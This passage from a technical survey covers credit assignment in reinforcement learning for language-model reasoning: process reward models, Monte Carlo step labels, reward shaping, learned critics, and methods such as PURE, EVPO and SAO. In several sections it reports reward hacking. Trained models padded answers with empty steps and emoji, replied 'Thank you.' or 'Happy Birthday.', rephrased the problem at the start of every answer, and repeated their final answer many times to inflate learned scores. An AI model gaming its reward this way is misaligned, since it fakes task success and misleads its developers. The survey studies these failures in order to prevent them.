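In theory, perfect guidance would do far better. It would multiply the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would be solved about 96% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from guiding only 20 tokens and from other sampling limits, but gains of one to three points on MATH suggest that the learned probabilities were far from exact.

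Q♯ did much better on an artificial task in which a model must find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Pretraining taught the model to pick the first branch at random. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, didn't correct this, but Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy. The choice of branch determines success, so there is one clear decision to learn, whereas mathematical solutions rarely have such a simple structure.

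### Larger models and longer responses

None of these methods has been shown to improve credit assignment for individual steps when training a large model on very long responses. DQO used the longest responses, up to 4,096 tokens, with a seven-billion-parameter model, but the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 averages more than five times that length on AIME problems. Q♯ was used with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only to steer them, not to train them.

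Later work has made more progress on reusing old responses. A*-PO, described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), estimates optimal values in advance and then needs only one new response per prompt. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and Guo, 2026) introduces OAPL, which is also based on optimal advantages. OAPL beat GRPO with importance sampling on competition mathematics and matched the coding model DeepCoder while generating a third as many responses during training. It still worked when the model writing the responses was more than 400 updates behind the one being trained. These results support one of the original reasons for trying Q-learning, that old data can replace some new samples, but they don't measure whether these methods identify good and bad steps.

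## Step values used as rewards and as guides for search

Developers can also use step scores directly, either as extra rewards during training or to choose which partial answers to continue. The process reward models that supply these scores measure quite different things, which causes much of the trouble with step rewards.

### Correct steps, promising steps and helpful steps

A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before, regardless of which policy continues the solution. Its value and advantage depend on that policy, and the integer problem from the first section shows how far they can differ from correctness. The last three rows add invented cases.

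| Step | Correct? | Value after it | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that n lies between −4 and 4 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Then lists only 1, 2, 3 and 4 | No | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| The same list, from a model that usually rechecks its lists | No | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Opens by noting that 1, 2, 3 and 4 all satisfy the inequality | Yes | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Opens by restating the question | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |

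In the third row, a wrong step keeps a high value because the model will probably correct it later. In the fourth row, a correct step has a low value because it leads the model to leave out zero and the negative numbers and so fail to solve the problem.

Researchers disagree about what a process reward should measure. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) argue that it should measure correctness, and that a value model should be used to predict success. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that it should measure progress, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. The choice depends on the purpose, since checking a proof requires judging correctness, while training a model to reach correct final answers requires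 a score tied to success.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive. OpenAI's PRM800K, the best-known set, relied on trained annotators with detailed instructions. Math-Shepherd replaced human annotators with Monte Carlo sampling, and its successors often sample eight continuations per step. A *soft label* is the step's Monte Carlo value, while a *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

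A hard label looks more like a verdict on correctness, but it also depends on the model that writes the continuations. If that model succeeds with probability $p$ after a step, the chance of a positive hard label from $K$ continuations is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With eight continuations, the blunder with a value of 0.1 gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. A correct step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time, gets the label "wrong" 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the second error less common but the first more common.

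Soft labels have a sampling problem too. Eight continuations allow only nine different labels, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, note that the noise is greatest for values near the middle of the range. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18. They trained the model to predict a distribution over the possible labels instead of a single number, which improved its choice of answers by about one or two points with almost no extra overhead.

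### The Qwen comparison

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels by training seven-billion-parameter process reward models on each. The first was Monte Carlo estimation on 860,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step. The second was a 72-billion-parameter model that judged every step of the same solutions. The third was PRM800K.

They tested each model with best-of-8 and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, a policy writes eight solutions to a question, the reward model picks the one with the highest product of step scores, and only its final answer is graded. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. It has 3,400 human-labelled cases, according to *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without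 them, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote of the eight answers | – | 66.2 | – |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, even though it had the least training data and its labels covered only MATH problems. On the olympiad questions in ProcessBench, it found the first error in 35.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 87.3% of correct ones. The model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.3% of correct ones. It rejected most of the correct solutions, as one would expect if its training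 labels marked sound steps as wrong whenever the sampler couldn't finish the problem.

Qwen's three label sources ranked in the opposite order on best-of-8, partly because policies often reach the right answer through wrong steps. People who checked a sample of right answers found more such cases on harder problems. A reward model that correctly marks these answers down can lose points in best-of-8, while one that misses the flaws loses nothing. On the 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located 1.2% of the errors and the model trained on human labels located 28.2%.

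Some reward models may mostly score the final answer rather than the reasoning that leads to it. In four published models, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, and the lowest score largely determines which response ranks highest.

How best-of-8 combines step scores also matters. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if it is the probability of eventual success. Ten values of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, although the chance of success is still 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that models with Monte Carlo labels chose better answers when only the last score counted, while the other models did better with the product or the minimum. None of the four beat a majority vote, and their results were within two points of each other, so this test provides little evidence about step-level judgement.

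ProcessBench is also biased, because it tests only correctness. A model that predicted the policy's success perfectly could still score poorly on it. The low scores of Monte Carlo models show that they are bad at finding errors, but not necessarily at estimating value.

### Cleaning up the labels

Zhang and colleagues filtered their data to keep only solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40%. On the filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Their final seven-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, where it was just ahead of majority voting. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt to check the steps. It can write out its reasoning before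 giving a verdict, which fits the earlier finding that a critic improves when it reasons before scoring.

Ding and colleagues later tried to remove the noise from the labels themselves. They compared where Monte Carlo labels and people placed the first error. The labels put it too early mainly on problems the sampling model found hard. On problems the model usually solved, the labels tended to put it slightly too late, because the model repaired the first mistake and failed only after more of them. The proposed correction uses soft labels near the predicted error, dividing each by the model's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. In the integer problem, the blunder's 0.1 becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the sound step's 0.9 becomes 1. This brings the label closer to measuring a change in value. ProcessBench F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1, without a stronger model to judge the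 steps.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human ones and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Sampling from a more capable model didn't improve agreement. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched the human labels 65.5% of the time, and those from a general 32-billion-parameter model 63.1%. A more capable model recovers from more mistaken steps, so more of those steps are labelled correct.

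Xie and colleagues' first remedy deals with repaired mistakes. Another language model reads each successful continuation, which counts as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step under test. This can't help a correct step that precedes a failure, because a later failure is no evidence about the step. For those cases, they train the reward model repeatedly and replace labels that strongly contradict its predictions. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the first remedy and to 57.4 with both.

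By early 2026, automatic labels could match PRM800K at finding errors, with far less human work. The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. The model from Xie and colleagues scored 75.9% in best-of-8, up from 71.5% with uncorrected labels but only 0.1 points above majority voting, which scored 75.8%.

### Why added-up scores change the goal

Using step scores as rewards creates a different problem, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose each step earns the value of the prefix it produces, and training maximises the total. In the integer problem, restating the question earns 0.5 but doesn't change the chance of success. Ten restatements earn 5, while the right answer earns 1. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep restating the question until it reaches the length limit.

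Paying for changes in value removes the incentive, since a restatement changes nothing. The general result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add to each step the reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a response that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted sum of these rewards is

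$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero once the response has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on the prompt alone, so every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount and the best response stays the best. It doesn't matter whether Φ is accurate.

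*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the decision process. In the classic failure, a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles because it received a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away.

The guarantee holds only if the learned score of the finished response drops out of the sum. Otherwise, the policy can still gain reward by ending its response wherever that score is too high.

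The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. With γ = 1 and full returns, the credit for a step becomes $R - \Phi(s_t)$, the outcome minus an ordinary baseline, so safe shaping doesn't change the expected gradient and can only change its noise. A shaped reward can do more if the learner doesn't use full returns or gives up part of the guarantee.

### What models did with summed scores

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed it in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they added step scores to the verifiable reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH with PPO, using a process reward model with Monte Carlo-style labels. The Qwen2 model learned to write long chains of empty steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", each scoring above 0.9, and later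 wrote single words and emoji. One such response earned a return of about 146. The model's final accuracy was lower than that of a model trained on the verifiable reward alone.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial solutions. Repeating a middle step of a correct solution, or adding nonsense at the end, raised the total score above that of the original. They proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

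$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Most steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost something, so padding no longer pays. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps and leaves the last step to the verifiable reward. The scores in between cancel, much as they do with a potential, and the total stays bounded. Both repairs stabilised training on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. (Clip does introduce an incentive in the other direction, because an extra step can cost something but can never earn anything.)

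Training can collapse even with an accurate reward model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on PRM800K that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the best earlier model in their comparison, and gave sensible negative scores to wrong steps. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Steps that planned the solution earned positive scores, while steps that tried to carry it out were often wrong and earned negative ones, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

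### Scoring by the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues noticed that people who use process reward models to choose answers often take the lowest step score, while people who train with them take the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

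In PURE, the worst step and all the steps before it share the blame, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. To work with existing software, PURE weights each score by a function that strongly favours the lowest one, then adds up the weighted scores as usual.

| Average on five benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
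| Verifiable reward only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, weakest step | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone roughly matched the verifiable reward, and reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps. The mixture did best on all three models, but its five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile because 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. The benchmark scores also come from the best saved checkpoint of each run.

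Taking the minimum of the step scores only delayed reward hacking. When the model was trained on step scores alone, reward hacking returned at about training step 270. The verifiable reward, which the team logged but didn't train on, dropped sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows, and a harmless remark gets a good score even when it is the whole answer. Taking the minimum also favors short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

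Other loopholes came from the baseline and the answer checker. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline per step instead of per token, responses with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one step. In a run with doubled step rewards, the answer checker passed a few long, repetitive responses that happened to end in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

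Two surveys list similar behaviour across the literature. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that add many correct but unnecessary steps, or write very few, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists meaningless repetition and right answers reached through wrong logic. In the experiments above, whether models write too much or too little depends largely on how training combines the step scores. Summing the scores favours padding, while using minimums or penalties favours writing little.

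### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues reward each step with the change in the chance of success, but they measure that chance under a second policy, called the *prover*. If π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, a step's effective reward is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, because the verifiable reward already produces the policy's advantages on average. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one almost always fails, so the advantages are close to zero in both cases.

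A convenient prover is the policy itself with $K$ attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does:

$$Q^\mu = 1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$$

In the integer problem, the blunder takes the policy from 0.9 to 0.1. With four attempts the fall is from about 1 to 0.34, still a clear signal. With 32 attempts the prover would succeed 97% of the time even after the blunder, and the signal nearly disappears. For policies that learn from exact values, Setlur and colleagues prove that the improvement from one small update is at least proportional to

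$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is large when the prover assigns very different values to the policy's possible steps. The second is negative when steps that are good under the prover tend to be bad under the policy.

The formula credits a step only with the change in the prover's value at that step, so it isn't strict potential-based shaping. If training also added the later changes, the intermediate values would cancel, leaving the outcome minus a baseline. Omitting the later changes lets the prover influence the direction of learning, but it also loses the 1999 guarantee, since a step that raises the prover's chance of success but lowers the policy's can still earn a bonus.

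They trained Gemma models of two and nine billion parameters on MATH, using a learned model to predict the prover's advantages. Final accuracy was more than seven points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the two-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both was the two-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, although the policies soon overtook it.

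Replacing the prover's advantage with its Q-value made training fail. The model began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in capitals, and in several runs it got stuck there. The prover can usually still solve a rephrased problem, so the step has a high Q-value, but its advantage is about zero. Setlur and colleagues note that the two rewards would be equivalent if each update included every possible step from a state, and they attribute the failure to the extra noise of Q-values in ordinary sampling. If the training software also summed the scores of later steps, using Q-values would also have changed the training objective.

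### A frozen critic as the only reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) tried replacing the answer checker with a trained critic. They first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and its critic with ordinary PPO at λ = 1, on about 563,000 checked responses. They then froze the critic. In the next stage, called Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), they used the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward and its earlier predictions as the baseline.

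The raw prediction made a bad reward because it was lower for long responses, even when the problem and the outcome were the same. In an early run, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell 17 points. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length separately for right and wrong responses, subtracted it, and used a threshold to convert the result to 1 or 0. This reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of 512 responses.

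Both corrections were necessary. The next table shows the results without the threshold as the length correction got stronger. Strength is the size of the correction relative to the score gap between right and wrong responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026, and PPO with the checker peaked at 25.0%.

| Strength of length correction | Peak AIME 2026 accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Change in response length |
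|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

The peak of 29.2% suggests that the critic's scores carried useful information beyond whether an answer was right, although it is the best of many noisy evaluations on 30 problems. The gain didn't last. By the end of that run, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about two. This can happen when a learned score of the finished response stays in the total reward. With the threshold, a response that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score, and three runs of more than 300 steps stayed stable.

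With both corrections, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 steps, against 41.8% for PPO with the checker. The starting policy scored 40.0%, so a method that learned nothing would have trailed PPO by only 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of stability than of learning. The reward also became more lenient over time, and by step 300 it approved 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points more responses than the checker did.

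Freezing the critic cut the time per training step by 28%, saving about 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Preparing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, though the same run also produced the starting policy.

The more distinctive benefit is that a critic can score unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half of all responses, RFPO averaged 47.6% on two benchmarks during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no responses finished, and only 21% of the responses that the critic scored above its usual threshold were correct. A policy trained on the critic's raw score under that limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1% in validation.

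### What tree search asks of a value model

Search uses the same scores without necessarily training on them. In AlphaZero, a tree of possible moves grows from the current position. At each position already in the tree, the program follows the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found below that move so far, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much to explore. When the program reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and that score updates the averages on the path back to the root. AlphaZero then trains the policy to imitate the search and the value network to predict the results of the games, and the cycle repeats.

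To guide search, a value model has to rank alternatives that share nearly all their history, and its scores must be comparable between short and long prefixes. Because search favors high scores, it also tends to select candidates that the model overestimates.

Li and colleagues measured how often their critic scored a prefix of a successful response above a prefix of a failed one. When the responses came from different problems, it did so about 96% of the time after 256 tokens, mostly because its scores reflected how hard each problem was. For attempts at the same problem, it did so 53% of the time at 256 tokens, 60% at 1,024 and 84% at 4,096. Early prefixes may differ little in value, but either way a search that branches in the first thousand tokens would get little guidance from this critic.

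Guo, Yang and colleagues listed process reward models and tree search among the unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one is correct, and they expected a learned step reward to lead to reward hacking and need resource-intensive retraining. For tree search, they had the language model mark its reasoning steps, searched for answers with a pretrained value model, and trained both models on the results. Text branches far more than chess, so they limited how far each node could expand, which left the search stuck in local optima. The value model guides every search step, and they couldn't make it good enough for repeated rounds of search and training to keep producing improvements. They accepted that both tools can help at test time, when a system chooses between answers or guides a search.

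### Where guided search has worked

Setlur and colleagues' results support that last point. Their *beam search* samples three next steps from each prefix in the beam and keeps a fixed number of the best resulting prefixes. They argue that ranking by value alone can waste places in the beam. A step that lowers a strong prefix's chance of success by 0.05 may push out one that raises a weaker prefix's chance by 0.20. Adding the prover's advantage to the score keeps more of the steps that improve weaker prefixes.

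Setlur and colleagues report that, on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, this search was more than eight percentage points more accurate on MATH than using an outcome model to choose among complete sampled answers with the same amount of computation. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it was also about eight times as efficient as beam search using values alone. A prover given 4 attempts worked better than one given 2 or 32, and the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

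*rStar-Math*, from Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft in 2025, comes closest to the full AlphaZero cycle. Each step combines text with Python code, and the search discards steps whose code doesn't run. The reward model learns from pairs of better and worse steps, because the search values were too imprecise to use as exact targets. After four rounds of search and retraining, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 90.0% on MATH with search, up from 58.8%. The code check gives rStar-Math reliable step-level feedback that ordinary reasoning text lacks, so its success doesn't contradict DeepSeek's failure.

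*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2025, avoids defining steps. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and uses it to choose between large blocks of text from DeepSeek's distilled models, then takes a weighted vote on the answer. This method beat majority voting and best-of-N. Longer blocks give the value model more to judge, and Li and colleagues' critic was also most reliable when it had more to judge.

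These successes haven't made AlphaZero's cycle standard for training. Li and colleagues describe recent reasoning and agentic systems, including Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1, as trained without a value network, which AlphaZero's cycle requires. Published work up to late 2026 gives more support for using learned step values in search at test time, where a misleading score can spoil one answer but doesn't train the policy to exploit the scoring error.

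## Learned critics against group averages on long tasks and large models

AlphaZero's kind of search needs a value network, but ordinary policy training can work without one, so a critic is worth the extra compute there only if it improves training. A critic can set a baseline that fits the prompt, so that failing an easy problem is penalized more than failing a hard one. It can also adjust that baseline as the response unfolds, which gives different steps different credit. GRPO's group average adjusts the baseline for the prompt but not for the step, and an average over the whole batch adjusts for neither.

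The invented policy from earlier solves half of its problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with values 0.1 above or below the problem's average along each response. Its right-or-wrong rewards have a variance of 0.25. Subtracting each problem's average reduces the variance to 0.16, and subtracting a perfect critic's prediction at every prefix reduces it to 0.15. Nearly all of the noise reduction comes from accounting for differences between problems, which a group average does without a second network. Tracking how the value changes within a response matters more when those changes are large.

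### The case for dropping the critic

The simplest argument against learned critics is the memory they need, since a critic is usually as large as the policy. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe training an agent with 122 billion parameters alongside a critic of the same size. Although the two networks took turns on the same devices, the first joint update ran out of memory. Critics also slow training, but this is a smaller problem. *S3AC*, a critic-based method for models of up to 397 billion parameters, takes 27% to 40% longer per policy update than its GRPO baseline.

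An untrained critic can also destabilise the policy. In an early run by Yang and colleagues, the critic's explained variance began at −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was more than 34 times that of the returns it was predicting. The explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps.

Moonshot AI's Kimi team gave a different reason for training without a value function in their 2025 report on the model Kimi k1.5. An accurate value function would penalise a mistaken step, but the team argued that models learn to notice errors and recover by exploring such steps. Rewarding only the final answer lets a model learn from all of its trial and error, as long as it recovers.

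The integer problem shows where this argument holds. Suppose a response lists only 1, 2, 3 and 4, then corrects the omission and reaches the right answer. With a perfect critic at λ = 0, the mistake gets −0.8 and the recovery gets +0.9. GRPO gives both +1. So value-based credit penalises the mistake, but it also gives the recovery the most credit of any step.

GRPO's leniency also disappears on average, because nine in ten responses with this mistake fail. A stronger version of the objection applies to both learned values and GRPO's outcomes, because both reflect what the current policy can do. A detour that usually fails now may succeed once the model has learned to check its work.

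### When a critic adds more noise than it removes

Since a critic's quality changes during training, a developer could use it only when it helps. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, published a rule for this in April 2026. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values across states, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $\sigma_R^2$ the noise that remains in the outcome even when the true value is known. With λ = 1, a constant baseline leaves a variance of $\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_R^2$ in the credit, and the critic leaves $\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_R^2$. The critic's explained variance is then

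$$\text{EV} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. In the example above, $\sigma_V^2$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.15. A critic with an error variance of 0.15 would have an explained variance of −0.2 and raise the variance of the credit from 0.25 to 0.30.

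EVPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates the critic's explained variance on that group. If the result is positive, it uses the critic as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's mean reward. Pan and colleagues note that a mixture of the two would be better in theory, but they consider the right weights impossible to identify without the true values. (TETHER, described earlier, does estimate a mixture from observed rewards.)

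EVPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a critic that estimated only the problem's difficulty would predict the same value for every response and score exactly zero. A positive score therefore requires some information about the responses themselves, although detecting that a finished answer is wrong would be enough.

EVPO's rule has some gaps. Explained variance ignores constant error, so a critic that is always 0.5 too high scores as well as a perfect one, but the offset adds noise to the gradient unless training later recentres the credit. The proof that EVPO never does worse than either baseline assumes the true variances are known, whereas EVPO estimates them from a single small group. EVPO also chooses the baseline using the rewards of the same responses it then scores, which can introduce a small bias.

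Pan and colleagues added random noise to a trained critic on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, to test whether critic noise harms the policy. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew. Training on both FrozenLake and Sokoban improved when they ignored the critic for the first few dozen steps, and also when they trained the critic for 200 steps before training the policy. They then compared EVPO with fixed choices, using three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on the interactive tasks and a seven-billion-parameter one on mathematics.

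| Best validation success (%) | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

PPO easily beat both critic-free methods on the three interactive tasks and narrowly lost to them on mathematics. EVPO came first on all four. Each score comes from the best checkpoint on only 32 test problems, with 16 attempts at each, so EVPO's three-point lead on mathematics could be chance. Its lead on Sokoban is too large to be chance, but some of it may come simply from ignoring the critic early in training, which would be unnecessary with a well-pretrained critic.

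Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. A higher threshold discarded a useful critic and led to late collapses. Training was slower with a lower threshold because the critic was noisy early on.

Raising a critic's explained variance above zero doesn't guarantee a better policy, however. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues doubled the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. This raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks were limiting improvement, because a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward never measures.

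### Why long tasks strain a group average

EVPO's results suggest that critics help more in interactive tasks than in mathematics. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, offer a mathematical reason. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of an action and $b^*$ the baseline that gives the least noise in a given state. Any other baseline $b$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g \rVert^2\right](b - b^*)^2$$

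to the variance of the gradient. The state's value is usually a good approximation to $b^*$, so the cost of using one group average throughout grows with the square of the distance between that average and the current value.

After the blunder in the integer problem, the value is 0.1 and the group average is 0.5, so the squared distance between them is 0.16. Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of 0, which gives a squared distance of 0.01. At this state the group average is worse than using no baseline, although it is a sensible baseline at the start of the response.

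An agent that searches the web can reach such states often. A single search may make the right answer likely if it succeeds, or nearly rule it out if it fails. Jiang and colleagues estimated values in a search task by grouping states in which the agent had received identical results. The mismatch between these values and the fixed baseline could become much larger as they allowed the agent more turns. In their training runs, GRPO was stable on short interactions but unstable on longer ones. PPO stayed stable but learned slowly while its critic was still improving.

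The paper's own method tries to assign credit to individual actions without a critic. It uses a pretrained text encoder to place each state and action in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then favours actions that resemble those from successful episodes. This is another attempt to pool evidence across texts that never share a state.

Groups also cause practical problems in long tasks. Training can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes, and by then the fastest attempts may come from an outdated policy. For a fixed number of episodes, a batch with eight attempts per task also covers only an eighth as many tasks as a batch with one attempt per task.

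### One response per prompt

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, keep the critic and drop the group. Their method, SAO, came out in July 2026 and trains on each episode as soon as it ends, with one episode per prompt. The critic has to supply the whole baseline, so most of the method is about training it well:

- It pretrains on a large collection of earlier episodes.
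- It takes two updates for every update of the policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen during reinforcement learning, because they produced unusually large gradients.
- When the credit calculation reaches the output of a tool, it jumps to the model's next action, since the model didn't write the text in between.

SAO also excludes tokens from the policy update if their probability has changed too much since the model generated them. This masking does not depend on the critic, and Hou and colleagues also tested it with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on the 2025 AIME and on BeyondAIME, a harder set, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can run Python code.

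| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, before it collapsed | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Mean of the prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement over plain GRPO, which collapsed after about 160 steps. The full method adds about four points on each test. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with masking scored 27.0%. Freezing the attention layers seems to matter a lot on AIME and hardly at all on BeyondAIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, which is too few to tell why.

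With the running mean of past rewards as the baseline, the model ended about where it started. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence for a trained critic. But GRPO with masking also uses one baseline per prompt and scored far higher, so the lack of step-level credit can't be the main cause of the failure. A more likely cause is that the stored rewards came from older versions of the policy. In a writing task where the preferred style changed during training, a similar running mean (over the last 128 rewards) also adapted more slowly than the critic.

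In another ablation, more relevant to step-level reasoning, Hou and colleagues gave each conversational turn a single value and a single credit, instead of one per token. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME and the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3%. The gap on BeyondAIME was four points. Finer credit seems to help, although the turn-level versions also set λ from the number of turns, so the final reward faded at a different rate.

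### Starting without a pretrained critic

The critic that SAO starts from isn't public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, tested SAO without it. They initialised the critic from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, gave it ten warm-up steps, and trained on two versions of competition mathematics, one where the model wrote a single solution and one where it could call a Python interpreter. They averaged accuracy over three years of AIME problems.

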